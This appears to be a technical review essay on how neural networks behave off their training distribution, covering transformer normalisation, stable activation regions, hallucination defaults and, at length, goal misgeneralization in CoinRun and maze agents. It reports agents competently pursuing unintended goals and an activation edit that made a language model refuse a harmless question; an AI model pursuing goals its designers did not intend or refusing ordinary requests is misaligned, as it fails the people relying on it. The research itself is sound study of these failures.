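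Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies much farther off-distribution. They trained the policies to decide how long buses should wait at stops, from 0 to 60 seconds, and then raised passenger demand to as much as 50 times its normal level. The table gives the median total return, in thousands, over ten training runs for two policies that differ mainly in the activation function of their hidden units.

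| Hidden units | Normal demand | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −770 | −919 | −1,076 | −1,314 |
| tanh | −786 | −986 | −1,087 | −1,239 |

Performance fell steadily, and neither activation function was better throughout. These results do not show whether the ReLU policy's actions stuck at a limit. At normal demand, a linear function of the state explained 70% of the variation in one strong policy's waiting times, and none of its actions had to be clipped. The paper does not report these figures for high demand. Multiplying demand also does not move the state along a ray, because the state includes quantities, such as the time of day and the bus line, that do not grow with the number of passengers.

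In a smaller experiment, the same researchers moved the starting position of a point mass up to 50 times farther from its target, which is much closer to scaling the state along a ray. Returns fell by several orders of magnitude. But the penalty was quadratic, so even an ideal linear controller with unlimited force would have incurred a penalty 2,500 times as large at 50 times the distance.

The predictions about a policy's actions on its tail follow from the ray lemma for any finite ReLU policy with unbounded inputs, but none of these studies tests them by reporting a trained policy's actions along a ray leading away from its data. Such a test would take little compute. Deleting the biases gives the predicted slope for any direction, and running the full network at increasing distances would show where its actions begin to follow that slope.

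## Do these predictions hold for transformers and language models?

The ray lemma and the results built on it apply to networks that compute a piecewise-linear function and whose inputs can be arbitrarily large numbers. Current language models are transformers, and almost no part of a transformer fits that description.

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Each token has a stored vector, which a user can't scale up by typing different text. The length of the text is also limited, so there are finitely many possible inputs, and none lies far out along a ray. Unfamiliar text can only differ from the training data in which tokens it contains and how they are ordered. Inputs can still be very large in transformers that take real numbers, such as forecasting models, and researchers can make a model's internal activations very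 large by changing them directly.

### What normalisation does to a ray

Each token's vector passes through the layers in what researchers call the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes each layer as making two additions to this vector. An attention block adds information from other tokens, then a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately, adds its own output. In most current models, each block first normalises its input.

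Write one such step as f(x) = x + F(N(x)), where N is the normalisation and F is the block. Multiplying x by a positive number t doesn't change N(x), apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Therefore

f(tx) = tx + c, where c = F(N(x)).

This is a straight line whatever F is, but its slope is just the incoming vector x, and everything the block has learned is in the constant c. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found this behaviour when probing language models along straight lines. In models that normalise the residual update, f(x) approached x + c for very large activations, so the team switched to circles, which keep the activation's length fixed.

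Most models normalise once more before computing the logits. As t grows, the direction of tx + c approaches that of x, so the logits approach fixed values. Because the logits stay bounded, the confidence theorem no longer applies. For example, if x = (1, 0) and c = (0, 2), the block turns the vector by 63 degrees at t = 1 but by only about 1 degree at t = 100. A sufficiently enlarged activation therefore passes through the remaining layers with its direction almost unchanged.

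This bound depends on the final normalisation. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, prove that it limits a transformer's output for all inputs, while normalisation inside the blocks does not, because the residual stream carries the original vector around them. For the same reason, the guarantee in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* for fully connected networks with one normalisation at any position does not extend to transformers. That paper extends the guarantee to other architectures only if the network begins with a linear layer followed by a layer normalisation.

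### Attention and feed-forward blocks

Attention computes a score for each token it can attend to, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. The weights vary smoothly, so the input space doesn't divide into finitely many regions with one affine map each, and the proof of the ray lemma fails. When one token's score is far above the others, attention nearly copies that token's value vector. With 41 tokens, a token whose score is at least 5 above every other gets at least about 79% of the weight, and one whose score is at least 10 above gets at least 99.8%.

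A feed-forward block is closer to the networks in the theorems. If it uses ReLU, the ray lemma and the tail-slope formula hold exactly for its input vector. With GELU, the tail slopes are the same, but the block's output only approaches a straight line as the input moves out along a ray.

Many recent models, including the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, use gated units instead. A gated block computes

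W₃[φ(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x],

where φ is a smooth relative of ReLU and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Along a ray, both factors can grow in proportion to t, so their product can grow in proportion to t². If φ were exactly ReLU, each ray would still end in a single region, but the function there would be quadratic. Two such blocks in a row, without normalisation, could grow like t⁴.

Rocha and colleagues argue that transformers inherit the limits of the feed-forward networks inside them. They are right about what those networks can represent, but normalisation keeps the networks' inputs at a nearly fixed size, so in an ordinary model the networks never operate far out on their tails. The networks can still receive vectors in unfamiliar directions, and the ray lemma gives no information about those.

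### Continuing a numerical function

Naim and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers to read pairs of real numbers (x, g(x)) for an unknown polynomial g and predict its value at a new point. In training, the inputs and the polynomial's coefficients lay between −1 and 1. At test time the researchers widened the range of the coefficients. The examples still determined each polynomial exactly, and ordinary least squares recovered it every time.

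The table gives the mean squared error for straight-line functions. The last column is the error of always answering zero, which can be calculated from the set-up.

| Range of coefficients | Standard transformer | Trained without final normalisation | Polynomial kernel regression | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.000009 | 0.000004 | 0.00002 | 0.44 |
| ±2 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.00009 | 1.8 |
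| ±3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.0002 | 4.0 |
| ±5 | 4.29 | 5.11 | 0.0007 | 11.1 |
| ±10 | 27.06 | 35.98 | 0.0023 | 44.4 |

For fixed inputs, the correct prediction is a linear function of the example answers, so a model that continued in a straight line as those answers grew could have been right. But the transformers' predictions grew too slowly and levelled off at what Naim and colleagues call boundary values. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) had already reported such limits, with estimates beyond them becoming either constant or chaotic.

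The final normalisation explains why a limit exists, but it can't be the whole cause of the errors, since the model trained without it did no better. Naim and colleagues also blame attention. As the new point moved outside the training range, the first layer's attention concentrated on fewer examples, until it effectively covered fewer than two tokens on average. But forcing attention to spread out did not repair the predictions, even in new models trained that way, so the concentration may be a symptom rather than a cause.

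Large pretrained forecasting models also tend to continue trends too weakly. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026) finds that they underestimate slopes, which makes their forecasts worse on strong trends but better on noisy series with hardly any trend. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) reports that three of them, Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, do poorly at continuing simple exponential growth. For TabPFN-TS, a forecasting version of TabPFN, *From Tables to Time* (2025) traces the problem to pretraining. Each training task split a dataset at random into examples and questions, so the correct answers usually lay within the range of the examples, and pretraining did little to teach the model to predict beyond that range.

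Some errors fit neither a straight line nor a constant. In *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), three forecasting models all predicted a decline in a series that had levelled off near 200. After 48 steps, the average forecasts were 128 for TimesFM-3, 98 for TimesFM-2.5 and 146 for Chronos-2, while the true series stayed near 200. The paper could not establish the cause.

Transformers can still do more than interpolate. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained two-layer models on cellular automata, in which a rule computes each cell's next state from the cell and its two neighbours. One rule outputs 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1. Changing any one cell reverses the output, so copying the output for the most similar patterns always gives the wrong answer. The models still learned to handle patterns missing from their training data, though not in every run. The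 geometry of rays makes no prediction about such rules, because they have no magnitude to extrapolate.

### The polytope lens

Linear regions can also describe what happens inside a network on ordinary inputs, as Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). Here a polytope is a linear region in the space of activations that enter a hidden layer. Its "spline code" records which later units are on and which are off, like the masks in the ray lemma. Neighbouring polytopes differ in the state of one unit and usually compute similar maps, so the paper suggested that a group of nearby polytopes might correspond to one meaning.

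"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" tested whether polytopes help explain what networks represent, using InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT-2 small, an early language model. When activations were grouped by similarity, most groups had a recognisable theme, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Grouping the spline codes also produced recognisable themes, although the codes record only which units are on. But many single directions in activation space also had a consistent meaning, so the result doesn't show that polytopes describe the networks better than directions do.

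They then measured the density of boundaries between two images' activations by counting the units that switched and dividing by the distance between the activations. In the trained classifier, boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and the difference was larger in later layers. An untrained network did not show this pattern.

A third prediction was that, as an activation was scaled up, the classifier's answer would change where the activation crossed many boundaries. The boundaries were densest between the activation and the origin and sparse farther out, but the answer changed in the sparse area. A simple explanation is the linear tail, where one logit can overtake another inside a single region, as in the earlier two-class example.

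Apart from this test, the polytope lens describes where a network changes from one linear function to another among familiar activations, while the ray lemma describes what the network does beyond the last such change. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into many "locally linear regions", but that phrase refers to the shape of a cloud of activations, not to the function the network computes on it.

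### Stable regions in language models

In a linear region, the output changes at a constant rate, which may be high. Researchers have also found regions of language-model activations, larger than linear regions, in which the output hardly changes. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with a mixture of the two prompts' activations, and gradually shifted the mixture from one prompt's activation to the other's.

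For dissimilar prompts, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, then stayed nearly constant again. The jump was absent before training and became sharper with more training and in larger models, up to seven billion parameters. During a single jump, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign, so these stable regions are far larger than polytopes. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

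Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced the flat stretches to the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large. Holding their outputs fixed removed the flat stretches, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The flat stretches also survived in a version of the model without layer normalisation. Polytope boundaries were denser at the jump, so the flat regions and the polytopes are related despite their different sizes.

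One explanation is that the layers correct small errors. Language models may store more features than they have dimensions. The features would then interfere with one another, and the model would have to suppress the interference. This should make it more sensitive to changes along a feature's direction than along a mixture of features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found this in six models, using directions for concepts such as wealth and gender. They summarised sensitivity by an exponent p, which is 2 if mixtures are no different from pure directions. It was about 2.3 for the concept directions and about 2 for random ones. The effect is modest, since at p = 2.3 a change along an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% larger to have the same effect as a change along either one.

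Finlayson and colleagues studied Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with seven or eight billion parameters. Activations from real text lay in basins, where the layers draw nearby points together relative to their surroundings. Artificial activations with similar statistics behaved differently at first but became more like real ones as they passed through the layers. Moving a single token's activation into another basin could change the model's behaviour, and in one case made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

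Finlayson and colleagues tested whether the basins matter by adding a fixed vector to the activations to steer English text towards Chinese. On text unlike the examples used for tuning, the best fixed strength produced Chinese tokens 74.8% of the time. Choosing the strength so that each activation landed in the neighbouring basin raised this to 77.9%.

These results suggest that a language model tends to return to familiar behaviour after a moderate disturbance to an activation, whereas a linear tail would carry it further away. However, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no flat region around artificial activations comparable to the one around real activations. The experiments also altered activations directly, so they don't show which basin an unfamiliar question will reach.

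### Answers to unfamiliar questions

A language model that lacks the relevant knowledge often invents a plausible answer, which researchers call hallucination. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that the answer depends on fine-tuning, the later training on example questions and responses. Some of those questions require knowledge that the model didn't acquire in pretraining. It can't learn a rule that answers them, but it can lower its loss by learning one "blind guess" for all of them,

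P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ ℒ(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples and sᵢ is the target response or reward for example i. This is the OCS computed from the unfamiliar examples alone. The hypothesis is that the model falls back on the same guess when it meets an unfamiliar question in use.

One study fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and short trivia questions. It measured how unfamiliar a trivia question was by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second model's approached 50% B and 50%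 C.

In the trivia experiment, one model learned to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar training questions, and it gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. A control model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" responses, but attached to randomly chosen questions, and its rate of "I don't know" did not depend on familiarity. The first model's behaviour was therefore due to which training questions had "I don't know" as their answer, not how many did.

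Reinforcement learning gave the same pattern. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so guessing blindly among four options scored −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed when abstaining scored −3, which is worse than guessing, and increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0.

This result resembles the OCS effect in behaviour but is not evidence for the geometry. The paper compares the two effects, and its lead author, Katie Kang, also led the OCS study. However, these experiments measured only outputs and did not test whether activations shrink on unfamiliar questions. The test questions also came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning questions. They were typical in form and subject matter, but unfamiliar because the model lacked the facts. The result can be explained without reference to an activation's length or its distance from the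 fine-tuning data.

Reward models also have a default score for unfamiliar answers, which depends on their training data. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. The models gave unfamiliar test answers high scores if all the unfamiliar answers in training were correct, and low scores if all were wrong. A high default is more dangerous because a language model trained against such a reward model learns to make more unsupported claims.

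The cautious reward model learned from Llama 2 7B's own responses, labelled for accuracy. On subjects unfamiliar to Llama, those responses were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The comparison model learned from GPT-3.5's responses, which could include correct claims that Llama could not check. The table gives the average share of true facts in texts written by the language models trained with each reward model.

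| Training of the language model | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example texts only | 47% | 45% |
| Plus reinforcement learning with the comparison reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Plus reinforcement learning with the cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the cautious rewards produced at least as many true facts as the model that was only fine-tuned, and far fewer false ones, so the improvement did not come simply from writing less. However, the cautious reward model had trained on text more like the text it later scored, since both came from versions of Llama 2 7B. The experiment does not separate this advantage from the effect of the low default score.

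## Is goal misgeneralization a failure far from the training data?

An agent whose goal misgeneralizes still acts skilfully. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The paper defines the failure as one where the agent earns little reward in the new environment, but the pursuit of some goal explains its behaviour better than an unoptimised rule does. If an agent stops doing anything sensible, the paper calls that a capability failure.

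To make the second condition precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes. p_agt(τ) is the path's probability under a mixture of agents that each pursue a different goal, and p_dev(τ) is its probability under a mixture of "devices", fixed rules that turn each observation into a move. A policy counts as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. They checked the definition on paths they built by hand in a 20-by-20 grid. In the table, a lower number means a more probable path.

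| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Shortest path to the goal in a new position | 10.5 | 30.5 |
| Shortest path to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 |

The path to the wrong place is millions of times more probable for an agent than for a device, while the random path is slightly more probable for a device. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so researchers judge a trained agent's goal by watching what it does.

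Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. They provisionally define "capable" as needing only a little further tuning to achieve it. One of their agents shows the difference between the two kinds of failure. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and in training it often had a partner that visited them correctly, so it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed. It steered skilfully around obstacles but incurred repeated penalties, even though its observations included them, and scored far below a random policy. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

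### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. In training, it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After 200 million steps of training on 100,000 generated levels, the agent reliably reached the coin. The researchers then put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

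The agent still picked up many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repetition of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference came from skill at avoiding hazards. Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

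Small changes to the training levels had a large effect. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of them, the agent missed far fewer coins, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coin over the rightmost fifth of every training level. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level, including places far to the left of any it had seen in training. If distance from the training positions had caused the original failure, these coins should have been missed as well. (This agent had a recurrent memory, so it was not a purely piecewise-linear network.)

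In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, the environment changes only because the agent keeps playing. The agent moves around a grid, earning +1 for each apple and −1 whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often all gone after a while, but the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which include periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

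### How far away are the test inputs?

None of these changes makes the agent's input much larger. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes drawn on a 25-by-25 grid, which the network receives as a 64-by-64-pixel image. Each grid square covers between six and seven pixels, so moving the cheese from one square to another changes about 13 of the 4,096 pixels. Two training mazes with different walls differ in many more. In the monster game, if the input marks each object with a 1 in its square, a grid without monsters gives a vector with a smaller norm than usual.

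The flipped view in the sphere experiment also keeps every pixel value within its range, but it rearranges the whole image. With the misleading partner, a single image may look ordinary, since it shows a partner heading for a sphere. Flipping the view changed the image more than the misleading partner did, and only flipping destroyed the agent's competence.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses mazes whose input is a 15-by-15 grid of zeros and ones with several layers, so the distance between two inputs can be calculated exactly. Suppose one layer marks the position of the cheese. Moving the cheese turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The length of the input vector stays the same, and the new input is √2 away from the old one whether the cheese moves by one square or by ten. Because every entry is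 0 or 1, an input can't be scaled up to follow a ray away from the data.

In one maze task, the cheese is in the top left corner in almost all training levels. If it is there in every level, the input entries for cheese elsewhere are always 0 in training, so one of them leaves its training range when the cheese moves. In a second task, the cheese lies on a dish. The two appear together all over the maze in training and apart in testing. If the input represents them in separate layers, every entry has been both 0 and 1 in training, and only the combination is new. Agents still learned to go to the dish unless about 1% of the training levels separated it from the cheese. In the corner task, about 10% of the training levels had to place the cheese elsewhere to prevent the failure. The failure therefore doesn't require an input that never varies in training, though such an input may make it harder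 to remove.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' formal account of goal misgeneralization does not involve distance from the training data. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is perfect for a substitute goal, such as "go to the corner", does badly on the intended one. If a share α of the training levels are distinguishing and every return lies between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere loses at most α on average, even if it fails completely on the distinguishing levels. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, it can therefore stop at this one when α is no larger than ε.

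### Camels in the desert

The best case for a geometric explanation comes from a remark by Xu and colleagues about their direction-coverage theorem. They point out that when features are spuriously correlated, some combinations are missing from the data, as when camels appear only in deserts. Direction coverage then fails, and the network may extrapolate incorrectly.

This argument also applies to inputs of ordinary size. A photograph of a camel on grass can lie in a direction missing from the training data even if it is no brighter or more detailed than any other photograph. The coin halfway along a level and the cheese away from its dish are also missing combinations. The maze entries that stay at 0 closely resemble the input that Xu and colleagues held fixed in the experiment where errors grew. One could go further and say that goal misgeneralization is simply a lack of direction coverage.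 The geometry would then at least identify the inputs on which a policy's behaviour has no support from the data.

This warning is sound but not very specific. Images never cover all directions, so it applies equally to agents that generalise correctly, such as the one that found coins anywhere after training on the last fifth of each level. It also does not indicate which goal the agent will pursue instead. The problem does not depend on ReLU units, since even a linear model can make the same mistake when two features always coincide, although it has no bends and no last region to enter.

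### Two features that always coincide

A constructed example with two weights shows how. Let c be 1 if a place contains the coin and 0 otherwise, and let e be 1 if the place is the end of the level. An agent scores each place by

w₁c + w₂(3e),

and goes to the place with the highest score. The factor 3 represents a feature that is more prominent in the input, as a tall wall is compared with a small coin. In training, c and e always coincide. The correct score is 1 when both are present and 0 when neither is, so the data require only that

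w₁ + 3w₂ = 1.

All the points on this line fit perfectly. At (1, 0) the agent responds only to the coin, and at (0, 1/3) only to the end.

Gradient descent determines which of them the model learns. With squared error, every training step changes the weights in proportion to (1, 3), because those are the inputs they multiply. If the weights start at zero, they therefore end at k(1, 3) for some k. Substituting this into the condition gives k + 9k = 1, so k = 0.1, w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The end contributes 0.9 of the score and the coin contributes 0.1.

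When the coin is no longer at the end, the end alone scores 0.9 and the coin alone scores 0.1, so the agent runs past the coin. The training input was (1, 3), with a length of about 3.16. The test inputs, (0, 3) and (1, 0), are shorter, with lengths of 3 and 1, and no unit has switched on or off.

The result also depends on the starting weights. From (0.9, −0.3), the same training ends at (1, 0), and the agent goes for the coin. In general, training moves the weights to the nearest point on the line. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) similarly describes the learning of goals as repeated projection onto hyperplanes.

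The ambiguity comes from the data, which give a whole line of weights the same training loss. The scale of the features, the starting weights and gradient descent determine which point on that line the agent reaches. Linearity only extends the result to other inputs. For instance, it implies that a coin signal ten times its usual size would score 1.0, more than the end of the level does. This is a prediction about a distant input, but making it requires knowing that w₁ is 0.1, which the linear form of the score does not determine.

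The example also suggests why rare counterexamples help, and why they sometimes don't. Suppose the coin appears without the end in 2% of the training examples, and the correct score for those examples is still 1. Only the weights (1, 0) now fit all the data. But the weights get close to the line quickly and then move along it more than 500 times as slowly, because so few examples push them that way. If training stops early, the agent still prefers the end. Consistent with this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made agents slightly more robust in the dish task.

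### Hidden layers and random seeds

Real networks have hidden layers, which could make the geometry matter again. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested how a feature's scale affects how much networks rely on it. They generated data with two features that each predicted the correct class 90% of the time, and made one of them up to dozens of times larger in the input. Linear networks showed little bias towards the larger feature, but networks with even one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units relied on it too much. If the difference in scale was large enough, they preferred the larger feature even when it was less reliable.

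The linear networks did better here than in the constructed example because the features were only partly correlated. This gave the data a single best weighting, which a linear network could find whatever the scale. The bias in the other networks comes from nonlinearity, but it cannot come from linear tails, because tanh units level off and have no linear regions.

An experiment with colours closely resembles the two-weight example. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze and trained over 1,000 agents. In a digital image, yellow consists of full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either the red or the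 green channel. In the training data, these two features always coincide.

The 100 agents in the study differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, many chose the line and others chose the gem, and most remained competent. Against a black background, agents choosing between a red line and a green line split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. A red line is a yellow line with the green channel set to zero, so the test object is again a smaller input than the training object. The same architecture and training procedure produced different goals, as one would expect if the data allow more than one goal and the starting weights help determine which one an agent learns.

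### Inside a maze-solving policy

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the competing goals inside one of Langosco and colleagues' trained maze agents, a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

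The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at some point. A simple statistical model predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the point of separation to the cheese, and the number of steps from that point to the cheese.

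The agent ignored the cheese more often when it lay farther from the training area, but that distance is measured within the maze. In the network's input, cheese two squares outside the training area changes about as many pixels as cheese twenty squares outside, so the result does not clearly support an explanation based on distance from the training data. The agent was also more likely to go to cheese that was close to the point of separation, even when the number of steps was the same, so its choice depended on what was nearby as well as on where the cheese had been in training.

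About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found eleven channels (grids of activations that each respond to one kind of pattern) that tracked the cheese wherever it was. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, which helps explain how a detector trained on cheese in one area can work in another. To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The agent's most probable action at the point of separation changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

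Changing the network's activations could also influence the two goals separately. Subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similarly constructed "top-right vector" made it more likely to go to the top-right corner, and applying both changes at once produced both effects. Adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector had little effect. So the two goals do not behave like terms in a simple sum, although an increase would also be hard to see if the probability was already near its limit.

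*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* traces the conflict to the last convolutional layer of the same network. When the activations of channel 121 in that layer add up to more than 30, the agent almost always goes up. In training-like mazes, when the sum exceeded 30 at a point of separation, the cheese lay upwards in 99.5% of cases and the agent went up in 99.7%. With the cheese outside its training area, the agent still went up in 95.1% of such cases, but the cheese lay upwards in only 39.1%. In the rest, going up led to the corner. A channel for "go right" showed the same pattern.

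The final layers thus responded to a strong signal much as they had in training, but the signal's relation to the cheese had changed. To check that the channel influenced the agent, the study set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is rarely useful. This raised the share of mazes in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The proposed explanation is that many such channels each push for an action, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and the final layers add up these pushes.

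This only partly fits the two-weight example, where nothing in the training data separated the coin from the end of the level. In these mazes, the cheese could be anywhere within the five-by-five area, so an agent that went to the corner and stopped would often have missed it. The training data therefore ruled out that strategy, but were consistent with heading for the corner until the cheese is near and then going to the cheese, which is closer to what the agent does.

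### Could a constant output pass for a goal?

An agent's action soon stops depending on its observations, whether its policy's output drifts towards a constant or grows linearly. For example, a maze agent that always moves up stops at the first wall.

Still, an average action can look like a goal. An agent trained with cheese at the top right has mostly moved up and right, so a policy that reverted to its average action would tend towards that corner. In CoinRun, it would tend to run right. One test by Langosco and colleagues gives this explanation some support. They let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, and all 114 times it reached the wall, it kept going right into an area it had never been in during training.

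The same test gives no sign of a growing value estimate. The critic rated states near the end of the level most highly, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference. If its estimate had continued to rise in a straight line as the agent moved right, it would have been highest beyond the wall. In the typical episode that the paper shows, it peaked just before the wall. (The agent's position is not itself an input, so this is only a rough test of linear extrapolation.)

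A constant action also cannot account for the rest of the behaviour. The CoinRun agent had to time its moves to avoid monsters, and the agent in the sphere experiment had to follow a partner whose route varied. The colour experiment is the clearest case, because the objects were in random places and no average action would lead to them. A trained agent took about four steps on average to reach an object, while an agent that moved at random took 96. Most trained agents still took about four steps when they chose the object the designer had not intended.

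A network that behaves like this must still distinguish walls, objects and paths in the new environment about as well as it did in training. The agent with the upside-down view, which got stuck near the top of its map, looks much more like a policy whose output no longer responds to its input, although agents can get stuck for other reasons too.

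## What does predict the goal an agent pursues in a new environment?

In the example with the coin and the end of the level, the agent's choice depended on the size of each feature in the input, the starting weights and the training updates. If real agents work the same way, their training history should help predict which goals they pursue in new environments. Brown and Young tested this on 298 maze-solving agents trained on different sequences of goals.

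### One goal, then another

Each agent moved around an 8-by-8 maze, which it received as a 128-by-128-pixel colour image. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for any step that did not reach it. The 12 possible goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Some agents trained only on a single goal, such as a red cross, for 3 million steps. Others did the same and then trained on a second goal for another 3 million. For 190 of the agents, the training mazes could also contain a second object that had no effect on the reward.

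Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young used all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. They ran each agent 100 times on each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if either.

Training did not reward consistent choices between such objects, so the agents could have behaved erratically. To find out, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and assumed that

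P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B))).

Scores of this kind cannot describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's comparisons correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the rest (excluding near-ties), compared with 50% for guessing. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, even for objects they had not seen in training.

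### Salience, persistence and order

Agents tended to go to objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross was the most influential feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the least. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

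An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses had a stronger preference for red but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on red crosses alone. A likely reason is that an agent that already goes to red objects has little left to learn from red crosses. In some of these sequences, the reward did not even drop when the goal changed. The order of the goals mattered when they shared a feature, but reversing it had no strong effect when they had nothing in common.

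### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's predictor, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the network with a much smaller model and simulates its training. It describes each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for "red" and a 1 for "cross". Ten adjustable numbers, w, stand for the agent, and the object's value to the agent is

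v = φ · Mw,

where M is a ten-by-ten matrix shared by all agents. In a maze with objects a and b, the predicted probabilities of reaching a, b or neither are in the ratio e^(v_a) : e^(v_b) : 1.

In a training stage with one goal and no other object, the predicted chance of reaching the goal is p = 1/(1 + e^−v). The simulation changes w by gradient ascent on

p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

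The entropy h(p) is largest at p = ½, so this term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The gradient is

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Mᵀφ.

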